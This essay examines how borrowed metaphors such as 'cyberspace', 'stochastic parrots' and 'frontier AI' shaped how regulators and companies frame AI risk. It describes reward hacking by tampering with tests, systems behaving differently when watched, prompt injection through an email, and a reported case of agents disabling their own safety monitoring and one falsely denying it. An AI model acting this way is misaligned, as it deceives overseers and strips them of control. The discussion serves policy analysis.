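# How borrowed metaphors shaped the way regulators and companies frame AI risk

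## What a borrowed metaphor is and how it can reach a law

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a borrowed metaphor is a word or comparison from another field that people apply to AI, its dangers or its regulation. Critics have called chatbots parrots. Other people want a nutrition label on AI products, call the most capable systems the frontier, or compare AI as a whole with the atom bomb. Each metaphor suggests what can go wrong and who should deal with it. For example, a food label suggests a role for a consumer agency, while a bomb suggests a need for governments and treaties. Observers disagree about whether these metaphors affect policy or whether people choose them to fit a policy they already have in mind.

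A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives an example in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of metaphors in AI policy: plaintiffs who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the programs sophisticated collage tools. An analogy spells out the comparison and draws a conclusion from it. Someone who makes a collage reuses other people's pictures, the program does the same with the pictures in its training data, so the company is copying. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because, he argues, people seem to process them in similar ways. Framing means describing an issue so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out and others get less attention. Critics of the lawsuit framed the dispute differently by comparing the program to an art inspector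 who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage metaphor leads people to see a taking, for which somebody should pay, while the inspector metaphor leads them to see study, for which perhaps nobody should.

### Language models and alignment risk

Much of the current argument concerns language models, the systems behind most chatbots. A language model predicts and produces text. It starts as a very large set of numbers, and its developers give it passages to continue. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct next word more likely. With enough text, the model can learn to continue almost any passage plausibly. The developers then train it further by rewarding the answers that graders prefer and the tasks that it completes. They often connect it to a web browser or a programming environment so that it can act as well as write. Developers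 may write down how they want the finished model to behave, but nobody programs that behaviour line by line. Developers rely mostly on testing to find out how far the training succeeded.

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, deceives those overseeing it or resists correction. Suppose a company rewards a programming system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system may learn to write good code. It may also learn to cheat without being told to, by altering the tests and reporting success, because that earns the reward too.

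Deliberate misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what a criminal asks, such as writing a fraudulent email. "Present harms" usually means harms already occurring, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and exploited labour. These categories overlap because "present" describes when a harm occurs, while "misuse" and "misalignment" describe its cause. Fraud with a cloned voice is both a misuse and a present harm, and a misaligned system can do damage today. The causes matter more for policy because they call for different checks. A rule about who may buy a system can stop some criminals, and an audit of hiring decisions can expose discrimination, but neither would necessarily catch a system that behaves well only while someone is watching.

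### Five stages between a word and a law

Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can affect how a society responds to a technology. The earliest is innovation, where a comparison can attract talent and money or drive them away. Some historians of the electric car argue that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. A comparison had the opposite effect in the Soviet Union, where Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man with machine, computer scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

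A metaphor can also influence who studies a technology's impacts. According to one account, the likeness between software code and legal text encouraged lawyers to examine how code affects the people subject to it, as well as how programmers write it.

The next stage is the regulatory agenda, the set of problems that officials take up. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines won support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause. Similar framings did less for the campaign against "killer robots", so a vivid phrase can fail. A vague phrase such as "ethical AI" may do better, because people who would disagree about any concrete rule can all endorse it.

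The word policymakers use for an AI system affects which existing remedies look suitable. Officials who call it a product will tend to turn to product-safety law. Maas objects that this approach can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing the system, as well as damage to fundamental rights that does not resemble consumer harm.

The last stage is legislation and court rulings. Judges in common-law countries reason from earlier cases, so a dispute over a new technology easily becomes an argument about what it resembles. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that likens a chatbot to a search engine may extend some of that protection to its maker, while one that regards the chatbot as a creator of content may hold the maker responsible for what it produces. Legislators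 can also write a metaphor into a statute, and judges may then read a term such as "frontier AI" in its ordinary sense, even if experts mean something else by it.

These examples come from many technologies, and most concern a single stage. They make it plausible that a metaphor can act at each stage, but they don't establish how often this happens or how strong the effect is.

Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (a pattern-matcher, an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, a frontier), what they use it for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). He listed concerns that each analogy raises for policymakers. Some analogies bring up alignment risk much more readily than others. For "optimisation process" he listed reward hacking, in which a system scores well on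 a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, while for "tool" he listed reliability and engineering. Scholars have paid little attention to this difference. In a survey of recent research, Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), Brigitte Nerlich found no academic metaphor analysis devoted to talk of AI safety, "guardrails" and "alignment".

### The precedent of "cyberspace"

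The internet consists of cables, computers and software, and people don't have to think of it as a place. The word "cyberspace" comes from fiction. William Gibson used it in a 1982 short story as the name of a machine, and in the 1984 novel *Neuromancer* for a shared virtual world. According to Scientific American's *What Is War in the Digital Realm?*, Gibson later called the word "evocative and essentially meaningless".

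American military planners gave "cyberspace" a meaning in the Department of Defense's 2006 *National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations*, which described it as a "contested domain" in which the United States needed freedom of action. "Domain" is the military term for a setting in which forces operate, such as land, sea, air or outer space. Once the internet is treated as a domain, it is easy to conclude that it contains adversaries, that an advantage there can be won or lost, and that the country needs forces trained and equipped to operate in it.

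The Department of Defense (2011) drew those conclusions openly in a later strategy. It conceded that the networks were man-made, often privately owned and mainly civilian, but still called treating them as a domain "a critical organizing concept". The concept allowed the department to organise, train and equip for cyberspace as it did for the other domains. The department had already activated the main institution, US Cyber Command, in May 2010, on the same site as the National Security Agency and under the same director. The command had components from the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. Maas counts it among the consequences of the metaphor, along with a larger military role in cybersecurity and the way lawyers have since applied international law to cyber operations. The case illustrates the later of the five stages but offers little on innovation, since the internet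 predates the doctrine.

Other metaphors were available. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Maas quotes, pointed out that "Information Superhighway" implies national funding and federal regulation, while "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself and is beyond regulation. The 2011 strategy also contained a competing metaphor, "cyber hygiene", which comes from public health and makes every user responsible for keeping software up to date. The Department of Defense wrote that good hygiene could deal with most vulnerabilities and malicious acts, but its new commands still followed the pattern of armies and fleets.

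Martin Libicki, in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), argued that treating cyberspace as a domain was the wrong way to understand both it and what armed forces can do there. The vocabulary remained in use, and Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, reasoned that because the country has soldiers for land, sailors for sea, airmen for air and guardians for space, it should build a service for cyberspace. They also made the practical argument that no existing service treats cyber forces as its first priority. A month earlier, however, an amendment to create such a service under the Army had failed in a Senate committee, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*. After some twenty years of the domain vocabulary, the country still had no separate cyber service, the institution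 the analogy most plainly suggests.

### The view that the words explain little

The creation of Cyber Command can be explained without the metaphor. By 2011 the Department of Defense was running more than 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. Intruders probed them millions of times a day and had taken thousands of files. The department had reason to set up a command whatever it called the internet, and reason to favour a vocabulary that gave it the job. This explanation is compatible with *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* in The Regulatory Review, which summarises Maas's argument and credits the term only with having "helped justify" the military's role.

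In AI too, officials and companies generally have interests before they have metaphors. Social media firms preferred to be called "technology companies" rather than "media companies", and the choice could decide which rules applied to them. Plaintiffs in a copyright suit had no reason to compare the defendant's program to an inspector. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, likewise describes metaphors as something that speakers select strategically and that political professionals have long put to practical use. If speakers choose metaphors to suit policies they already favour, the metaphors and the policies would match even if the metaphors had persuaded nobody. Repetition can also turn a metaphor into a catchphrase with a different meaning for each user, as the summary of CSIS's *When Good Metaphors Go Bad*, a think-tank paper, describes in cybersecurity. Such a catchphrase can hardly steer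 anyone towards a particular policy.

The sceptic's account can be partly answered. People who choose a word for advantage expect it to influence somebody, perhaps a judge or an undecided committee member, and in some experiments changing the metaphor has changed which remedies people prefer. Officials also inherit vocabularies and may reason from them in good faith. But people can be wrong about a word's influence, and officials may use an inherited word only out of habit. The sceptic's account would be hard to defend if a policy changed when the word changed while everyone's interests stayed the same.

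### Three questions to ask of any AI metaphor

Maas recommends asking what a metaphor brings forward, what it leaves out and what follows for regulation. For alignment risk, three narrower questions are useful:

1. Does it allow the system's own behaviour to be a source of harm?
2. Does it place checks before release or after?
3. Could its remedy detect a misaligned system?

The word "product" allows for harm that no user intended, because products can have defects. But a misaligned system might behave better when an inspector is near, which a faulty brake does not do. Volkswagen's diesel cars did run cleaner under test, but only because engineers had programmed them to. The word is also ambiguous about when regulators should act, since they approve medicines before sale but often deal with other goods through recalls after something has gone wrong. Either way, a check tied to the sale comes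 late if the company is already using the model internally. An ordinary safety test would catch a system that misbehaves openly, but it could miss one that recognises the test, unless the inspectors also examined the system's internal workings or its behaviour when it had no sign of being watched.

A metaphor that does badly on all three may still serve another purpose. "Collage tool" has no bearing on alignment, but it may help a plaintiff argue a copyright claim.

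### What documents can establish

Most of the evidence about metaphors in AI policy is text. A hearing record, the official transcript of a legislative hearing with its written statements and later answers, shows who used a word, when, and in reply to whom. Statutes and their drafts show whether the word, or a mechanism from the field it was borrowed from, got into the law. Counts of news articles show when a phrase became more or less common, though the totals depend on which outlets an archive covers and how often it stores the same news agency story.

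Influence is much harder to establish. A senator may repeat a phrase to dismiss it. A written statement enters the record whether or not any legislator reads it, and private meetings over the wording of a bill may leave no public transcript. A widely reported accident can prompt both a metaphor and a law, with neither causing the other. Stone warns that researchers who analyse texts can lend their claims false authority by citing experiments from other fields without checking that the experiments and the claims are about the same thing. When a search doesn't find a phrase, it shows only that the phrase is missing from the documents searched, and the idea may still have arrived under another name.

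Chronology alone is weak evidence of a metaphor's influence. The military called cyberspace a domain in 2006 and activated Cyber Command in 2010. The order would be the same whether the metaphor helped produce the command or planners had wanted one all along and wrote the doctrine first to justify it. Better evidence would be a sponsor's explanation of where a provision came from, or a draft that changed after a witness testified.

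## The view that language models are "stochastic parrots"

"Stochastic parrot" came with a definition, unlike "cyberspace", which was vague enough when military planners took it up that they could give it the meaning they wanted. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the term for a language model that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Its four authors were the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who worked at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. The paper appeared in March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT.

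The individual outcomes of a stochastic process are random but follow a pattern in the long run. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of poker, where nobody knows which cards will come next, but over enough deals the share of hands with two aces settles at a known figure. A language model produces text in a similar way. After the words "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 15%, and divide the rest among thousands of other words. The program draws one word at those odds, adds it to the text and starts again, which is why the same question can get different answers. To parrot something is to repeat it without understanding, and a stochastic parrot does so with random variation.

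### Text that nobody meant

The argument begins with how people communicate. A speaker chooses words with an eye to what the listener already knows, and the listener infers the speaker's intention from them. People do this even with a stranger's letter, by forming a rough picture of whoever wrote it. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no intention for the reader to infer and no picture of the reader, and that it could not have acquired either because its training data contained only text, never the act of sharing a thought with someone. Because readers still form a picture of a writer, Bender and colleagues described the coherence they find as "in the eye of the beholder".

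Part of this view comes from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Bender and Alexander Koller. They held that language pairs form (sounds or marks) with meaning, and that a system trained on form alone has no access to meaning. Weil (2023), in the New York Magazine profile *You Are Not a Parrot*, calls the paper "the octopus paper", after its thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful reply because it has never come across a bear or a stick. The theory therefore implied that imitation should fail when a problem is new.

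By 2020, language models could already imitate human writing well. Older models usually predicted each word from the five or fewer before it and soon drifted off topic, but OpenAI's GPT-3 could stay on a topic for paragraphs. When two researchers prompted it with a question about a Russian mercenary group, it produced a whole question-and-answer sheet that gave the leader's year of birth, past commands and city of residence. The sheet reads as if somebody had researched it, but GPT-3 generated the answers without looking anything up.

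The practical problem for Bender and colleagues was that text can now enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for whether it is true. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software rendered his Arabic post "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They expected errors to be even harder to spot in longer, more fluent passages than in that short phrase. They also expected deliberate abuse, such as extremists filling a recruitment forum with generated posts so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people.

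### The costs of scale

Bender and colleagues asked in their paper's subtitle whether language models can be too big. BERT, a Google model they dated to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. The researchers objected to this growth on several grounds, most of which don't depend on whether the models understand anything.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about energy use. It cited an estimate that a single project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. That project included an automated search through many possible model designs. The same research estimated that one ordinary training run of a basic BERT model used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper also questioned whether the environmental burden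 was fair, noting that rising seas threaten the Maldives but nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. That concern applies whichever energy estimate is used.

Bender and colleagues also argued that even a very large collection of web text is not representative. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Attempts to clean the data could skew it further. The makers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", mostly related to sex. This removed pornography, but Bender and colleagues expected it also to reduce the amount of text that gay and transgender people had written about themselves.

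"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a team gathers data without recording what is in it and ends up with too much to document afterwards. The paper recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget would cover. Any developer who followed that rule in 2021 would have had to build smaller models. Three of the paper's four authors had already worked on ways of documenting data and models, including the model cards that people now liken to nutrition labels.

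Nearly all of this advice was for researchers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has one sentence on regulation. After suggesting that developers might watermark generated text, the paper asks whether any policy could effectively regulate the use of such models, and leaves the question open.

### From Google to general use

The paper became news before it was published. In late 2020, managers at Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", though its bibliographic record gives Mitchell's real name.

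Bender collects press coverage of the paper on a page called *Stochastic Parrots*. It includes stories that VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review ran in early December 2020. Both headlines are about Gebru's exit from Google, and neither mentions parrots. The dispute probably did more than the metaphor to attract the paper's first readers outside the field.

The phrase spread more widely after the release of ChatGPT. Days after the release, in December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to Tyson's *LLM?*, a note on a podcast episode with Bender, Bender thought Altman had totally missed the point. Bender and colleagues had asked what a reader should make of text without an author, but Altman's joke was about whether human minds work any differently from language models.

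The list of interviews and articles that Bender keeps under the title *Media* shows how loosely editors came to use the phrase. In a March 2023 headline, La Repubblica quoted her, in Italian, as calling ChatGPT "only a parrot". Le Monde wrote in an October 2024 headline that chatbots are like parrots and repeat without understanding. In July 2025 the Swiss broadcaster RTS attributed to her, in French, the words "AI is a stochastic parrot", and added that it has no capacity for reasoning. Editors often compress what people say to fit a headline, so this is weak evidence of what she said and better evidence of what audiences heard, which was a verdict on AI as a whole. By August 2025 an education journal had interviewed her about the phrase's effects on popular and educational debate, in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025).

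### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its opening sentence warned of risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence" and cited supporting research in a note. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," the first work listed in that note, had denied that language models understand language at all.

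The four authors replied on March 31. As quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals and pointed out that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. They attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices, according to the summary of their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the site of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people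 don't have.

The two sides agreed on more than their exchange suggests. In the text that Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced, the signatories said that society must not leave decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders", and they endorsed limiting the growth of computing power used for training. Bender and colleagues had also wanted developers to stop assuming that the next model must be larger. The two sides disagreed about the cause of harm. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, which treated the system's own conduct as a possible danger. In the reply, responsibility for harm lay with whoever deploys the system. A legislator who accepted only the reply would have good reason to regulate companies, but little reason to test whether a model misbehaves without being told to.

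### A phrase that is hard to find in legislative records

One search of congressional material and one of Hansard, the official report of UK parliamentary debates, found no legislator using the phrase "stochastic parrot", and therefore none proposing a remedy in its name. Two searches could have missed some uses, and neither covered the European Parliament, but they should have found the phrase if it were common in debates.

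The phrase "stochastic parrots" is one answer to a question that British legislators have also asked. At a UK Parliament committee session on large language models, a member asked Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, to explain what they are. Lawrence began by calling them a form of machine learning and said he was uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence".

Even Bender did not use the phrase "stochastic parrots" in her written testimony to Congress. She was a witness on October 18, 2023, at a joint hearing of two subcommittees on managing the risks of AI, which the House Science Committee lists as *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (Bender, 2023) has fourteen footnotes, and none cites the 2021 paper.

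She compared ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock answer when shaken. If asked what to have for lunch, it may answer "Signs point to yes", so players soon learn to ask only yes-or-no questions. She argued that ChatGPT users likewise shape their prompts so that whatever comes back will read as an answer. The comparison restates the 2021 argument that readers supply the meaning.

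Her remedies also followed from the paper but went further. She asked for disclosure whenever people face automated decisions or synthetic text, documentation of training data and performance, and a named person or organisation accountable for every output. She also said that people harmed by an automated system should have some recourse, and that the government should fund research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society. On documentation, she cited three proposals that between them involved all four of the parrots paper's authors. The paper's ideas therefore reached Congress, at least in writing, without the metaphor.

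### Whether the phrase helped or harmed policy

The best argument for the phrase is that it warned people early that fluent text could be false. In 2023 millions of people used chatbots that could invent a court case or a biography in faultless prose, and anyone who knew the phrase had a reason to check. If the system means nothing by its output, a company also can't blame the chatbot for a defamatory answer as it might blame an employee, and attention turns to the people who chose the data and sold the product. Bender told Congress that computer programs can't take responsibility, so a person or an organisation must.

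The 2021 paper contains almost nothing about the workers who label data and screen abusive text. Its authors discussed them in later statements, and Bender's testimony cited press reports about workers in Kenya. The phrase "stochastic parrots" made the authors prominent, and they used that prominence to raise the subject of labour, which the phrase itself doesn't bring to mind.

The objection to the metaphor is that it can mislead people about what the technology can do. A lawmaker who hears that chatbots only repeat likely words may reasonably infer that they can't pursue a goal or mislead an inspector, and would then have no reason to fund tests for either. Bender encouraged this inference in her 2023 testimony, which described existential risk as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us" and called talk of malevolent thinking machines a deflection and a distraction. But alignment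 risk requires neither sentience nor malice. A programming system that earns its reward by tampering with the tests that check its code is a problem whether or not it understands what it is doing.

However, the parrot metaphor might encourage more caution than talk of intelligence does, because someone who believed a system was a parrot would be unlikely to let it near a bank account or a power station. That seems right for decisions about where to use these systems, but the metaphor is less helpful for deciding how to check them. If errors are random, an inspector can estimate how common they are from a sample of outputs. This method fails when a system behaves well under inspection and differently elsewhere, and the metaphor gives inspectors no reason to expect that.

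There is little evidence that the phrase had influence in either case. No bill is known to include a clause because of it, and no legislator is on record as rejecting safety testing because of it. A prominent witness made the dismissive argument to Congress, but the testimony doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

### The claim about capability in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

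Nobody had written that proof before, so the model can't have repeated it. It recombined familiar words and symbols, as human mathematicians do in every proof they write. The least accurate word in the 2021 definition is "haphazardly". A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so stitching phrases together without regard to where the argument is going would not produce a correct one.

One defense of the definition is that it doesn't cover current systems. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, whereas developers now also reward their models for completing tasks. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means the paper can't be used to show what current systems are unable to do. Bender did not use this defense in 2023, when she told Congress that ChatGPT's "only task" was to produce a likely next word, although OpenAI had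 already trained it further on human ratings of its answers.

Language models may succeed at mathematics because mathematics is a matter of form. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" allowed that they could succeed at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and a proof is perhaps the purest example, since a computer can check one without knowing what it is about. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only by intercepting messages, might fail to advise someone facing a bear and still do well at geometry. This explanation may be correct, and a proof won't settle whether such a system grasps meaning. But if manipulating form is enough to solve a problem that had been open for eighty years, regulators can no longer rely on the absence of meaning to limit what a system can do.

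Mathematics doesn't test deception, which matters more for alignment risk. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that month, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Bender would presumably object to the word "denied", because a denial implies an intention, but the false report would have misled an engineer who relied on it whether or not the agent intended anything.

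Some sympathetic critics have had doubts about extending the metaphor to agents. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a writer who had coined "stochastic flocks" for agentic systems gave personal rather than empirical reasons for dropping the term. The writer thought the parrot metaphor had attracted so much "irrational vitriol" because women had written the paper, and had come to feel that borrowing the field's language was a kind of appropriation.

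### Bender's replies and what survives

Bender answered her critics in a May 2026 essay and in an interview with Gwendolyn Rak, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, which IEEE Spectrum published on June 30. She said she had never applied the phrase to "AI" in general and had not meant it as an insult.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) supports her on both points. The sentence that introduces the phrase is about a language model. Near the end, the paper discusses reducing the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition, where a model helps choose between possible transcriptions of speech. The phrase there describes one use of the technology, generating text for people to read, and expresses no contempt for its other uses.

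Applying "stochastic parrot" to all of AI would contradict Bender's view of the term "AI". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe a system by what people build or use it to do, and to assign agency to those people. By that standard, "stochastic parrot" was a stopgap meant to counter the more flattering metaphor of a mind.

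Her clarification settles what the phrase meant and who stretched its meaning. It doesn't answer the objection about policy, because people concerned with alignment are worried by an argument she made in her 2023 testimony without using the phrase. She told legislators that looking for harm in the technology itself distracts from the choices of human actors. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are at least a partial counterexample. People built and deployed them, and OpenAI should answer for the result, but nobody had chosen that behaviour, and a rule about corporate accountability would not have revealed it beforehand.

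Much of the paper holds up without its claim about capability, though regulators can no longer treat the phrase "stochastic parrots" as reassurance about what the systems can't do. Readers still mistake fluent text for somebody's considered word, and they can make the same mistake, with more at stake, when an agent reports that it has finished a job. Somebody should still have to answer for that text. The case for documenting training data is as strong as it was, because a model that can prove theorems can also absorb prejudice from the web. The dispute over energy has moved from training runs to data centres. Gebru told Duran (2026), in the November podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centres aren't really necessary.

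## The view that the danger lies with "frontier" models

The term "frontier model" singles out the most capable language models, unlike "stochastic parrot," which plays down what language models can do. The frontier metaphor suggested opportunity for most of its history, but in policy debates since 2023, a frontier model has usually meant a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities. Developers train foundation models on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Those who use "frontier" this way expect the gravest risks to come from a handful of the newest systems, and they want governments to watch the few companies that build them.

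### From the American West to guided missiles

In American history the frontier was the moving edge of white settlement. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner made it the central idea of a famous 1893 essay. *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers* (2024) summarises his theory as follows: settlement advanced like a tidal wave, made wilderness habitable, and gave Americans their distinctive identity and values. The theory explained much less about the people who already lived there. In the 1980s historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick began to argue that settlers had used the idea of the frontier to justify taking what they wanted.

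In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, described science as an "endless frontier". Ten years later a writer in an American ordnance magazine placed guided missiles "at the frontier of our technology", meaning that they were new rather than that they were dangerous. Brigitte Nerlich found the missile example in the Oxford English Dictionary while tracing the term's history for Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

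Nerlich also searched a database of news stories for the phrase "frontier AI". The phrase first turned up around 2018, often in Chinese sources. That March, China Daily reported that China would train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic articles in Nerlich's results came from Chinese researchers in 2019 and dealt with medicine and finance. The medical article included a call for ethical rules, but "frontier AI" there seems to mean only the latest research.

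### A definition built on danger

By 2023 researchers concerned with extreme risks had begun to use the word too. A paper by Toby Shevlane and others that year still defined it by comparing models, applying it to those that were close to or better than the best existing ones and that also differed from other models in scale, design or abilities. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made danger part of the definition. It described frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", and required those capabilities to be serious enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

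Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. The last is a form of alignment risk. The definition covers models that "could" have these capabilities, so the rules apply to a model before anyone knows what it can do. It excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They left such programs to other laws, reasoning that anyone who builds one can foresee the harm.

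Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models pose three problems for regulators. One is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had sometimes improved suddenly. Some researchers called these jumps a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring, since a test that gave partial credit might show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Abilities can also appear after release. Users discovered that many models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more when connected to a search engine or a calculator.

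Developers also can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. Users find prompts that get around its safeguards. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, so that an AI assistant that reads it sends the user's data to the attacker. Anderljung and colleagues added that controlling the behaviour of powerful models was a largely unsolved technical problem, so harm might occur even without an attacker.

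The remaining problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. After Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week. Someone might also steal a model before its developer releases it.

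Because of these problems, Anderljung and colleagues recommended intervening at every stage, from development onwards. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people could control it, and outside experts would check the work. If a developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. They also recommended using the best available techniques against models that might be deceptive, and warned that a model can behave differently in testing and in use.

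The proposal therefore took alignment risk seriously, but the frontier metaphor did little to convey that risk. A frontier marks how far people have got. The word doesn't suggest that what they find there might deceive them, so the definition had to include the danger explicitly.

### Governments and companies adopt the term

On July 26, 2023, three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They gave minimising risks as a reason for creating it, but defined frontier models without reference to danger, as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

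In April, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, saying the new name reflected the team's focus. Making Science Public reproduces the government's definition and one from a July blog post by Markus Anderljung and two co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The definitions have the same wording, and both describe models with capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". This is unusually good evidence that the government took its definition from researchers, but weaker evidence that the metaphor changed policy, because the taskforce and its budget came before the new name.

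The government then made the term central to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. It published a background paper titled *Frontier AI*, which it described as a discussion paper and not a statement of policy. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration on the safety risks of frontier AI, which had 29 signatories by SPYSCAPE's count. Matthijs Maas observed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that "frontier AI" was central to the summit, much as "general-purpose AI" was to the European Union's AI Act.

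At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, so the promise covers loss of control only if a company's safety framework does. Some of these frameworks have "frontier" in their titles, but readers can't tell from the word whether a company has promised to check its models for deception or only for the ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks.

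The official meaning of "frontier" had also shifted by the time of the Seoul summit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* uses a British government definition from that time, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. It omits the dangerous capabilities that had distinguished the 2023 definition from older uses of the term.

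*Frontier AI power and the public interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, criticizes governments for presenting this period as a turning point in history and then settling for voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and safety institutes with few powers. That is a fair description of what the summits achieved, though some legislatures later wrote "frontier" into binding law.

### How policy staff chose the word

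People who work on AI policy openly discussed which term their audiences would receive best. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written after the launch of the Frontier Model Forum for people explaining extreme risks to non-specialists, especially in government. It advised them to avoid terms with "unnecessarily negative connotations" for a particular audience.

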